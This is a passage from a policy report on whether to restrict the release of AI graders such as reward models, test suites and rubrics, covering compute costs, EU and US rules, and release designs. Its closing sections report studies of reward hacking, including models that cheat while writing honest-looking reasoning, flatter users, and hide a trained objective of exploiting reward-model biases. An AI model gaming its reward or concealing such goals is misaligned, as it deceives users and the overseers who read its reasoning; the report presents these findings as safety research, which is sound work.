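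They tested the scores in three ways. First, they used each score to choose one of an agent's eight attempts at each task, on four benchmarks of tool use, online shopping and customer service. Second, they tested whether each score could tell successful attempts from failed ones in two customer-service settings. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. Third, they tested whether each score could identify the step at which a team of agents made its decisive error. On one of the two sets of cases, the progress advantage came close to a method trained specifically for that task. The table covers the first two tests, with AUROC averaged over four agents.

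| Scorer | Best of 8, Gemma4-4B | Best of 8, Qwen3.5-9B | AUROC, airline | AUROC, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (average attempt) | 33.1 | 54.7 | – | – |
| WildReward-8B, a trained reward model | 33.1 | 54.8 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| ThinkPRM-14B, a trained process reward model | 33.6 | 54.9 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted as a judge | – | – | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Progress advantage | 38.8 | 62.1 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
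| Perfect choice | 45.4 | 67.5 | – | – |

The two published reward models were almost useless for choosing among attempts, while the progress advantage captured about half of the possible gain. On these tasks, releasing either reward model would add nothing for anyone with the two checkpoints. But about three-quarters of the gain came from shopping and airline service. On AgentDojo, one of the tool-use benchmarks, a single attempt without random sampling beat the attempt that the progress advantage chose, by 48.5 to 43.3 with Gemma and 94.8 to 91.8 with Qwen.

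The prompted Claude judge was clearly better in retail, which had 114 tasks compared with 50 for the airline. Oh and colleagues also chose, for each task, whichever way of combining the token scores worked best. This inflates the method's results, although they report that one fixed choice still beat the alternatives.

One agent's checkpoints can grade another agent's attempts. The pair of Gemma checkpoints distinguished successes from failures in the Qwen agents' attempts at airline tasks with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.73, so a developer may not need matching checkpoints for the agent being trained.

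The main practical obstacle is finding the right reference, which is the model that reinforcement learning started from. Companies often publish a base model and a finished model, but the starting point is usually an unpublished stage between them. Oh and colleagues tested the score on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, using 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. With the true reference, choosing attempts by score gave a successful one every time. With the base model as the reference, it beat random choice by only 4.1 points. Using a blend of the base and final weights closed about 60% of the gap between those two results. Developers who publish intermediate checkpoints therefore also give others a better grader.

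None of these experiments used the progress advantage to train a policy, though Oh and colleagues cite earlier work that trained reasoning models with similar ratios. The gains may be limited, because if a developer trains the reference model with this score as the reward and keeps the same penalty, the best possible result is the trained model that supplied the score, which was already available to download. The method could add something when the developer trains a different model or pushes beyond the original training, but errors in the score matter most in those cases.

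### Training a reward model

A developer can also build what nobody has released. Training a network takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the text and four to work out the adjustments. Take a reward model with 8 billion parameters and the 26 million preference pairs that Skywork AI kept for its V2 series, and assume 1,000 tokens for each answer, including the prompt. Each pair contains two answers, so the total is

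$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (26 \times 10^6 \times 2 \times 1{,}000) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

where FLOP counts arithmetic operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ per second, this takes one H100 about 1,700 hours, or 64 of them a little over a day. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning from a base model used about 100,000 GPU-hours, nearly 60 times as much. With 290,000 well-chosen pairs, the reward model would need only about 19 GPU-hours. Anyone who can afford to train a capable agent with a reward model can afford to train the reward model.

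Preparing the preference data costs extra. Generating 52 million 1,000-token answers with another 8-billion-parameter model takes a third as many operations as the training run, though at lower efficiency, and language models then have to label the pairs. The larger expense is probably human labor. If a person needs ten minutes to check a pair with a search engine and a code interpreter, checking 20,000 pairs would take about 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. Skywork AI's comparison of human and machine filtering suggests that developers can't easily skip this work.

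Developers who build their own reward model can also start from the same model lineage as their policy, as Malik and colleagues recommend for reinforcement learning. Published reward models often come from a different lineage. Their weights may then contribute little, even when the preference pairs used to train them would save a developer months.

### Work without a good substitute

For chat, school and competition mathematics, and short programs, the substitutes are good enough that withholding a grader would delay a competent developer by only days or weeks. This weakens the case for restricting graders in those subjects. It also raises the question of whether to restrict open general models, because every substitute described here except the closed API begins with one. A prompted judge is a general model, voting and self-play train one on its own answers, the progress advantage compares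 two versions of one, and a new reward model starts from one. If a rule kept graders closed but general models open, developers could still make most of the graders they wanted, and the judges they could make would improve as open models did.

The argument is weaker for long agent tasks, where step scores are valuable and hard to replace. Oh and colleagues tested the progress advantage only for judging finished attempts, not as a reward for training. The argument is also weaker for problems at the edge of a model's ability, where the most common answer is likely to be wrong and an open judge may make the same mistake as the policy. A stored answer or a carefully written test helps most on these problems.

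Other gaps arise because the facts a grader relies on are hard to obtain. A general model can apply a medical rubric, but it may not know everything a specialist would include in one. It can write tests for a software project, but someone still has to rebuild the project as it was before the fix and confirm that the tests accept correct repairs. In research on AI training methods, a general model needs a steady supply of real experimental results to keep grading well. For work whose results take years to appear, developers have no good substitute for an open grader, and hardly any such graders exist in the first place.

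In most of these cases, the hard part to replace would be the data, such as expert rubrics, human-checked preferences, prepared software tasks or experimental results. Publishing such data alone could help other developers more than publishing another reward model.

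## How current and proposed rules treat graders

Most rules for advanced AI apply to models based on how general they are and how much computation was used to train them. Graders tend to fall outside these rules because they usually take little computation to train, and a model that returns only a number doesn't look general. Even when a law covers a grader, it mostly requires documents and risk assessments, and the developer can still publish the grader.

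### The European test for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the simpler test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that meets these criteria is still excluded if it can only do a narrow set of tasks, and an unusually general model qualifies even if it doesn't meet them.

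The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. It can revise the guidelines when needed, but in May 2026 the original text was still the version on its download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

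Consider a scalar reward model made from Llama 3.1 8B. Meta trained that base model on about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, that took

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

Training the reward model on 26 million preference pairs adds only about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Its total training compute is well over 10²³ FLOP if the base model's training counts, and about a fortieth of that threshold if it doesn't. The Commission does count the training behind any weights a developer starts from, at least when it assesses the most powerful models. But the reward model fails the test either way, because it can't generate language.

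The reward model could still qualify if it is unusually general, which depends on whether grading poems, code and medical advice counts as one task or many. The Commission's closest example is a speech transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. That model generates text, and people may speak to it about anything, but the Commission treats transcription as a narrow set of tasks and concludes that the model is not general-purpose. By the same reasoning, grading is narrow whatever the subject. The transcription model learned only to transcribe, whereas the reward model inherits most of what it learned from a general chat model. But the test is what a model can do, so the origin of its weights probably wouldn't change the result.

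This leaves a gap for scalar graders made from closed frontier models. Such a grader would probably not count as general-purpose, even though it contains most of the original model. The company's duties for the original model might still discourage it from publishing the grader, since they include reducing systemic risks and protecting the model from theft.

A generative reward model, by contrast, produces text, and one built on a modern language model will usually exceed 10²³ FLOP of training compute. The transcription exception applies only if the model can do little besides grading, so a developer can't avoid the classification just by labelling the model a judge. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard graders did about as well on general exams as the models they were built from, so they would be hard to describe as narrow.

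Even so, most people who fine-tune a grader from someone else's model would have no new duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 8B, a third is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 100 times the compute used to train on the 26 million pairs. Anyone who exceeds that threshold has to document only the modification, including the new training data.

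A developer who counts as a provider can also use the open-source exemption. If the weights, architecture and usage information are public and the licence is genuinely free, the developer doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Outsiders could learn something from the summary about how a company made its grader, but not enough to retrain it. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, whose providers must also evaluate them, report serious incidents and keep them secure.

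Article 25(4) of the AI Act normally requires a company that supplies a component for a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring, to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and help needed to comply with the law. It exempts anyone who publishes tools, services, processes or components, other than general-purpose AI models, under a free and open-source licence. A test suite or answer checker published under such a licence is therefore exempt, and a scalar reward model most likely is too. A generative judge may not be, because it could count as a general-purpose AI model. It is also unclear whether the article covers graders used only in training, because they aren't part of the finished system.

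### Which computation counts

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The European Commission generally wants providers to count toward that total all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it lists exceptions, including computation used to train reward models.

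| Computation | Does it count towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's own parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that isn't public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training any existing weights that the model starts from or incorporates | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training reward models and value functions (models that predict future reward) | No |
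| Training the teacher model in distillation | No |
| Evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) that don't improve the model | No |
| Running a grader to score answers during training | Not expressly addressed |

Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a policy and 4 × 10²⁴ on the reward models that train it. Only the policy's computation counts, so the model is below the threshold. If both counted, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ and the company would have to notify the Commission. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models, but the company has no automatic duty to notify the Commission about such a model.

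The compute figure for the reward models is very high if it covers only preference training, since that much compute is enough for about 1,600 runs, each training an 8-billion-parameter model on 26 million preference pairs. The figure is more realistic if it includes pretraining. For a 70-billion-parameter base model trained on 15 trillion tokens, pretraining alone takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a company could turn such a model into a grader.

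The computation used to generate discarded answers counts, as long as the data isn't public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the 10 that a grader rates best, the computation for all 100 counts. The Commission's reason is that the developer had to generate all 100 to find the 10. The developer also needed the grader to find those 10, so the same reasoning could apply to it, but the computation used to train the grader is exempt.

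*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre, gives a practical reason for not counting the computation used to train auxiliary models. It is very hard to work out how much of the final model's ability comes from that computation. The study still recommends counting the computation used to run a frozen preference model that guides training.

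The Commission neither adopts nor rejects that recommendation. Its general rule seems to favor counting the compute used for scoring, because scoring contributes to the model's capabilities. The exception for auxiliary models covers only their training, and scoring answers to decide a parameter update is not a purely diagnostic evaluation. But this isn't explicit in the guidelines, and a provider could argue that the compute used to run a reward model should be excluded along with the compute used to train it.

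The compute a grader adds depends mostly on its size relative to the policy. Running a model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it, so a grader as large as the policy adds 25% to the compute used to generate answers and update the policy. An 8-billion-parameter grader adds about 3% for a 70-billion-parameter policy. A grader that writes out its reasoning adds more. If a model has used 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including 4 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning, counting an equally large grader would add 10²⁴ FLOP and take the total past the threshold.

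Erben and colleagues' examples show how hard it is to decide which grader computation should count toward a developer's total. For the Allen Institute's Tülu 405B, GPT-4o rated answers before training, and the developers turned the ratings into preference pairs. Erben and colleagues leave out the computation behind those ratings because other developers could reuse them, but they would count the computation of a frozen preference model that scores fresh answers during training. A developer could therefore reduce its total by collecting ratings in advance. A developer that pays for a closed judge through an API also can't see how much computation the judge uses.

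*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Epoch AI wrote with policy staff from Google DeepMind, is more critical of the current approach. It argues that regulators miss the compute used to train and run reward models, even though the quality of the feedback determines what reinforcement learning can achieve. According to the article, OpenAI researchers credited their 2025 gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad partly to a "universal verifier".

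Counting the grader's computation would solve only part of the problem, because a small amount of computation can have a large effect. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1, which it guesses was built on GPT-4o with less than 10% more training computation. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. Part of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer, so the gain doesn't measure the value of a grader. But if a good grader has a similar effect, its share of the computation will be a poor measure of its importance.

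### State laws and export controls in the United States

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to "frontier models", meaning foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definitions don't mention reward models or other graders, so the law doesn't make clear whether "reinforcement learning" includes the computation used for scoring. A foundation model must also be designed for generality of output, so scalar reward models, which output only a score, don't qualify. Graders built on Llama 3.1 8B also used less than 1% of the threshold amount of computation.

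A generative judge made from a frontier model could be covered as a substantially modified version of that model. Its developer would then have to publish a transparency report when releasing the judge, but the law would not forbid the release.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and some models made by knowledge distillation from a frontier model. It defined distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model or its outputs to give a smaller model similar capabilities. Reinforcement learning from a judge's scores is not normally supervised learning, so a developer could have used a frontier judge to train a smaller model without triggering the distillation clause. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

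Federal export controls mostly have not covered open graders. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted published weights. In May 2025 the department announced it would rescind the rule. Export regulations also generally exclude software and technology that anyone can obtain freely. Controls on AI chips are more relevant, because they limit the training that a grader is used for.

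### A proposed limit on training and research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, has drafted far stricter rules. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit both the scale of AI training and research on more powerful methods. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

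The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, so training a reward model counts, but writing a test suite does not. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. Above that level, the developer must hand over its training code and data for inspection, use only approved techniques and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP.

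The table applies these limits to some of the graders and training runs discussed earlier. For the two runs known only by their GPU-hours, the totals are based on a rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per GPU. That rate is probably too high for reinforcement learning, so the true totals could be several times lower.

| Training run | Estimated FLOP | Treatment at that estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters, 290,000 pairs | 2.8 × 10¹⁹ | No approval needed |
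| Reward model, 8 billion parameters, 26 million pairs | 2.5 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |
| Reward model, 70 billion parameters, 26 million pairs | 2.2 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| DeepSWE's reinforcement learning | 1.3 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning from a base model | 1.4 × 10²³ | Banned |

The limits therefore restrict using a grader more than making one. A small team could train a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model in less than a week on 16 H100 chips, the most that the draft allows outside monitored facilities. It could then publish the weights without breaking the limits on training. Anyone who wanted to use the model in a large reinforcement-learning run would need permission, or couldn't do the run at all.

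The restrictions on research could still affect publication. Article VIII covers improvements to training methods that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose systems or dramatically reduce the computation they need. A research division would classify such work as controlled or banned. Governments would have to prevent banned work and refrain from sharing it, including by "publishing" it or "providing controlled tools".

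The article doesn't mention graders. A rubric for medical answers would probably be allowed, because the draft permits and encourages research on specific applications that doesn't advance general capabilities. A verifier that made reinforcement learning work across many kinds of task would be an obvious candidate for restriction, even if its training took less than 10²² FLOP. The general-purpose reward models that companies already publish are harder to classify. Training another one by a known method on new preference pairs arguably doesn't improve methods, but it might still make other people's training more efficient. The research division would have to decide, and it could propose changes to the boundaries as the technology developed.

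The draft would have less effect on graders that are already public. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using models whose weights are available, and aim instead to prevent large amounts of further training. People could still get better answers by using best-of-n with an existing model and grader, which isn't a training run because it changes no parameters. However, the draft would require monitoring of large clusters of chips.

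### Licences and terms of service

The most direct restrictions on graders come from private contracts. Most leading companies ban customers from using their models' outputs to train competitors. A score or written verdict is an output, so a customer who uses a closed model to grade a competing model during training is likely to breach that ban.

OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 let customers use its outputs to develop models that mainly classify or organise data, provided they didn't distribute or sell those models to others. If a reward model counts as a classifier, a company could have trained one privately on GPT-4's verdicts but not published it. It is less clear whether the company could then have used the reward model to train a competing chat model, since GPT-4's verdicts would affect that model indirectly, through the reward model's scores.

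Open licences differ in whether they restrict using a model to train others. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict what people train with it. Meta's licence for Llama 3, from April 2024, prohibited using the model or its outputs to improve other companies' language models. Three months later, the Llama 3.1 licence replaced that prohibition with a naming requirement: anyone who trains a model using Llama or its outputs and then distributes it must put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. This requirement seems to apply when Llama itself acts as the judge, but it is less clear whether it applies when the scores come from a reward model that a third party made from Llama.

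These terms are difficult to enforce. A company that sells access to a judge can watch for unusual use and close accounts, but the owner of a grader that others download cannot see how they use it. Training on a model's answers may leave recognisable phrases in the new model's output, whereas training on a grader's numerical scores copies none of its text. The owner would often have to rely on the trainer's own account of what it used.

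A developer could publish a grader with a licence that forbids using it to train general agents. In Europe, the developer could then lose the open-source exemption, which the European Commission reserves for licences that allow free access, use, modification and distribution. If the grader counts as a general-purpose model, losing the exemption would mean more paperwork than releasing the same weights without that restriction.

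## What a release rule for graders would have to settle

Lawmakers wrote current AI rules with general models in mind, so the rules affect graders mostly by accident. A rule aimed at graders would have to settle five questions: which artefacts it covers, whether a grader is classified the same way as its base model, whether the subject it grades matters, whether its compute counts towards the total for models trained with it, and whether the duties apply to whoever publishes the grader or to whoever trains with it.

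The answers depend on the purpose of the rule. A rule meant to keep general agents closed should focus mainly on graders that cover many kinds of work, while one meant to prevent biological or cyber attacks should focus mainly on a few graders that cover dangerous subjects. A rule that serves one purpose well may do almost nothing for the other.

### The five questions

The natural definition of a grader, anything that scores an AI system's output for use in training, would make poor law because whether a file counted would depend on what people did with it. In the date-library example, the developers wrote their tests to catch bugs, and the tests became a grader only when someone used them to train a model. A legislator could instead list the artefacts covered. A list limited to model weights would be easy to apply but would miss rubrics, which anyone can combine with an open judge such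 as gpt-oss-120b and use in place of a reward model. A list that included all tests and marking schemes would cover a large share of the world's software and most school exams. Hosted services that return scores are easier to control because the owner can keep logs and close accounts, although customers can save the scores and train their own grader on them.

Releasing a grader made from a closed model can leak most of that model, which is a good reason to put both in the same class. That reason doesn't apply when the base model is already public. Christian and colleagues report that the choice of base model, Llama or Gemma, accounts for over a quarter of the variance in how differently ten open reward models rank one-word replies. So the base model affects what a grader rewards, but so does the rest of its training. Many graders also have no base model. If GPT-5 writes a rubric or a checking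 script, the file contains none of GPT-5's weights, and whoever writes the rule would have to decide whether to put the file in GPT-5's class anyway.

A grader's subject is a good guide to its potential for misuse, but it doesn't reliably show whether the grader helps train general agents. Training on questions about PDF documents made a model better at office tasks, and practice on nine simulated tabletop tasks improved a robot controller's results on many others. A regulator who looked only at those graders' subjects would probably have approved both as narrow.

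When the European Commission counts a model's training compute, it leaves out the compute used to train reward models. Including it could count the same computation twice when graders are open. If a developer trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward model also made from Llama 3.1 8B, adding the two totals would give about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice the compute actually used, because Meta trained the base model only once. A test suite would add nothing to the total because it has no training compute, yet tests supplied the entire reward when Together AI trained its software agent. A grader's training compute is therefore a bad measure of its contribution, however a rule counts it.

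The last question is who has the duties. Publishers know how a grader works but not who will use it or on what model. The people who train with it know both, but a regulator may never hear of a small run. A publisher could estimate the risk by training a policy with the grader before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable test. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained it on tasks about hazardous subjects, partly using public test sets. It then withheld the resulting weights and all but a high-level account of the method. OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of GPU time. A university group that had to match that budget before publishing a reward model probably wouldn't publish one.

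### Exempting graders or classing them by base model

The simplest rule would exempt all graders. For chat, mathematics and short programs, a competent developer could replace most open graders within days or weeks, so restricting them would hurt researchers more than it would slow anyone training an agent.

However, a full exemption would also cover graders made from closed frontier models, so a company could publish nearly all of such a model by calling it a judge. Supporters can reply that companies already have commercial reasons to keep those weights secret. This is a fair answer to the worry about deliberate release, but it is less reassuring if a company treats a scalar grader as a harmless by-product because it outputs only numbers.

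Classing each grader by its base model would close this gap. A grader made from a closed model would stay closed, and one made from an open model could be open. Applying this rule would take little judgement, and regulators could check developers' claims about a grader's base model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that testing whether two particular models were trained independently takes little computation. To run this test, a regulator would need the developer to provide access to the closed model's weights.

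This design ignores the graders that have contributed most to training open agents. Test suites and answer checkers have no base model, so they would all pass. The rule therefore can't make reward signals scarce, but it can serve the narrower purpose of stopping people from releasing a closed general model under another name. It would restrict outside researchers very little, because most open graders already come from open models.

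### Graders for hazardous subjects

A third design restricts only graders for hazardous subjects, such as certain biological and cyber tasks. Its appeal is that it affects very few graders, and misusing one of them could do far more harm than misusing another chat reward model.

In biosecurity, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for data in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. They sort pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to how much each type might help an AI model learn dangerous capabilities. The lowest level has no restrictions and contains the vast majority of biological data. The next requires managed access with audit logs, and the higher levels add identity checks, approval of each use and screening in advance. The system would apply only to newly created data. They also argue that controlling the data needed to make a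 model dangerous would lessen concerns about releasing models openly. Similarly, a strict rule for a few graders might make it easier to leave the others unrestricted.

The evidence behind the proposal is mixed. Bloomfield and colleagues cite biological models that did worse on hazardous subjects after their developers left out the relevant data. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites tests in which people recovered hazardous content from such a model. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise their levels if models could generalise well enough from large amounts of a few types of data, such as genetic sequences alone. A rule for graders would have a similar weakness, because a policy could learn part of a hazardous skill by training on harmless tasks.

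Evaluation sets that their makers keep unpublished also offer a precedent. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 542 prompts that tests whether models refuse dangerous biological questions and still answer ordinary ones. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts, and each prompt went through three rounds of expert review. The nonprofit SecureBio, which made the set, considers requests for access from AI developers and from organisations with a record in safety research. Three small commercial models vote on whether each response contains what the user asked for, and they agreed on about 96% of the answers they graded. SecureBio names these models but restricts access to the prompts, which suggests that a rule for hazardous subjects should concentrate on expert questions, answers and rubrics, since general models can do the marking.

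The biggest difficulty is that the same grader can be used for both attack and defence. A grader that recognises dangerous answers is useful for training a model to refuse, but someone could reverse its score and reward them. The two uses are especially hard to separate in cybersecurity, where finding a flaw is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it. A broad restriction would take tools away from people trying to make systems safer. Supporters of a restriction can answer that the list of restricted graders should be short and technical, with doubtful cases left free, and that the few developers who need a restricted grader could apply for access. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend clear rules of this kind for data, after criticising earlier American policies that relied on scientists to judge what was "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment.

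### Monitored access

A fourth design gives approved users supervised access to sensitive graders rather than closing them entirely. The grader could run as a hosted service that returns scores, or it could sit in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where researchers bring their code to the data and take out only results that someone has checked. England's OpenSAFELY gives researchers access to health records in this way. With a grader, a researcher would bring a policy model into the system, train or test it there and take out the measurements.

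But vetting can fail. Marshall and colleagues recommend giving verified scientists access to some risky biological knowledge, but they warn that users may share or fake credentials, that some institutions supervise people better than others, and that checking someone's identity reveals little about their intentions. They also say that nobody has yet systematically used this kind of verification for AI biosecurity.

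Access control doesn't have to identify every dishonest user at sign-up, because the operator can also look for signs of training in how customers use the service. DeepSeek graded about 5.3 million answers in its run from a base model, and a service could notice one customer asking for millions of scores. But a simple cap on the number of scores would also stop legitimate research. Looking for biases by scoring every possible one-token reply takes about 256,000 scores per question for a reward model made from Gemma, so 20 questions would take 5.1 million, almost as many as DeepSeek's whole run. The operator would therefore have to look at what the customer was scoring. Millions of one-token replies to a few questions are of little use for training an agent, but thousands of long attempts at software tasks would be a reason to ask what the customer was doing.

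Who decides on access matters as much as the technology. Bloomfield and colleagues report that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to consider requests for genetic data, and that scientists have complained that some decisions look arbitrary or aimed at unpopular lines of research. They want guaranteed deadlines, a right of appeal and a neutral arbiter. Neutrality would be even more important for reward models, since the company that owns one has an obvious motive to refuse researchers looking for embarrassing biases.

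### Regulating the training run

The last design lets anyone release graders and regulates large training runs instead, roughly as MIRI's draft agreement does. Training an agent with a grader requires computing power, and large clusters are easier to find than files. Small labs could publish any grader they liked, and the burden would fall on the few organisations able to train the strongest agents.

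Its weakness is that a threshold high enough to spare ordinary researchers would miss small runs. It would miss the robot controller mentioned above, which needed only about twelve hours on eight GPUs, and best-of-n, which involves no training. Supporters can point out that a rule on graders would have missed the robot controller too, since its only reward was the simulator's own record of success. They can also accept missing some small runs in order to leave ordinary research alone. Those misses would matter more if small runs began to produce much stronger agents, and lowering the threshold far enough to catch them would mean inspecting university labs.

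### Six artefacts under the five designs

The table assumes that the 8-billion-parameter reward model comes from an open base model, that the very large generative one comes from a closed frontier model, and that the first five artefacts have ordinary subjects.

| Artefact | Exempt all graders | Class by base model | Restrict hazardous subjects | Monitored access for sensitive graders | Regulate training runs |
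|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-checking script | Free | Free, no base model | Free | Free | Free to publish, large runs that use it need approval |
| Software test suite with containers | Free | Free, no base model | Free | Free | Free to publish, large runs that use it need approval |
| Scalar reward model, 8 billion parameters | Free | Free, like its base | Free | Free | Free to publish, large runs that use it need approval |
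| Very large generative reward model | Free, including the general model inside it | Closed, like its base | Free | Hosted service only | Free to publish, large runs to make or use it need approval |
| Set of rubrics | Free | Free, no base model | Free | Free | Free to publish, large runs that use it need approval |
| Grader for dangerous biological or cyber tasks | Free | Depends on its base, free if it is a script or rubric | Closed | Approved users in a secure environment | Free to publish, large runs that use it need approval |

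Every design would let anyone publish four of the six artefacts. The designs disagree only about the very large generative reward model and the hazardous grader, so the choice between them matters less than the dispute over releasing graders might suggest, at least for most of what researchers now share. But a release rule is unlikely to keep general agents closed. All four designs that focus on release would allow publication of the test suite, which has helped to train the best-documented open software agents, and only a rule on training would affect its use.

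A government could combine designs. It might classify graders that contain model weights by their base models, restrict graders for a short list of hazardous subjects while giving supervised access to those who need it, and regulate large training runs separately. Even then, a rubric collection broad enough to help train a general agent would remain unrestricted, and so would small training runs.

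### What open graders have let outsiders study

Restricting releases would hinder outside safety researchers, who have learned a good deal from graders and environments they could download. How much it would hinder them depends on which artefacts the rule covers, since different studies have relied on different ones.

Research on reward hacking mostly needs open environments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, is the clearest example. Anthropic had reported that models which learned reward hacking in its own coding environments also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. The three researchers wanted to study why, but they had neither Anthropic's environments nor Claude's weights, so they couldn't tell whether the result held for other models. They called this "a blocker". They repeated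 the experiment with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters and coding environments whose graders had deliberate flaws.

Their models learned to exploit the flaws in most conditions, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One 7-billion-parameter Olmo model behaved badly in 65% of trials of a test about framing a colleague, yet its overall misalignment score was only 12.8%. Golechha and colleagues also found, as the original study had not, that with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a policy could learn to cheat while writing out reasoning about solving the problem honestly. Developers often read a model's reasoning to catch cheating, so they could miss it under this training setting. The researchers published their code and some of the trained models, so others can check the finding.

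Other groups have released tools for the same kind of work. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* introduces three open environments in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learns to cheat, including a medical chat where it cheats by flattering the user. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built a set of programming problems that are easy to cheat on and compared ways of detecting the cheating. An AI judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. AI judges are therefore also useful for supervising agents, and a rule that made good judges hard to get would weaken that supervision.

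To study values, researchers need the reward models themselves. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, scored every possible one-token reply with ten open reward models and found that the models systematically undervalued references to some groups, including Black people and Jews. This may be a side effect of training them to penalise hateful text, which often mentions such groups. A chat assistant trained with one of these reward models could pick up the same bias without anyone intending it. Even models trained for similar purposes disagreed with one another, so developers can't treat them as interchangeable. Christian, Kirk and colleagues say researchers had rarely studied reward models before, largely because few were public.

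The open replication of Anthropic's "hidden objectives" experiment relied less on open graders than it might appear. In the original experiment, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a team secretly trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even when it knew the ratings were flawed. Four other teams then investigated the model, and three discovered its objective.

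Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, made a public version from Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films. They then had it write several answers to each prompt, trained it to prefer those that exploited the most biases, and trained it to hide this behavior. The finished model also exploited biases left out of the preference training, and it almost never disclosed its behavior under automated questioning. Looking inside the network was more promising, since the researchers found a feature that became active when the model exploited a bias. They didn't hold an auditing game, so it is unclear whether finding this feature would have led a team to the hidden objective.

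The project released a model and its training data, but no reward model. It used a general language model with grading instructions to identify which answers exploited the biases. Keeping reward models closed would not have affected this work, but closing the weights of large general models would have made it impossible for outsiders.

### Whether vetted access would preserve this work

Vetted access could accommodate some of these studies better than others. A hosted service that returns only scores would be enough for scoring every one-token reply, if the operator allowed that many requests. Christian, Kirk and colleagues also searched for high- and low-scoring phrases of several tokens, using gradients, which show how the score would change with each part of the input. An ordinary scoring service doesn't return gradients. The later study of inherited values also needed the underlying language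 models' probabilities and newly trained reward models. Researchers could do such work in a secure environment that held the weights and had enough GPUs. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that these environments are expensive to run, and they want the US Congress to fund one that small labs could use.

Even a well-equipped environment would make results harder to check. Bloomfield and colleagues would bar researchers from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. If a similar rule applied to ordinary graders, Golechha and colleagues could have reported that their models cheated but couldn't have published the models. Other researchers would have had to apply for access to test the claim about misleading reasoning.

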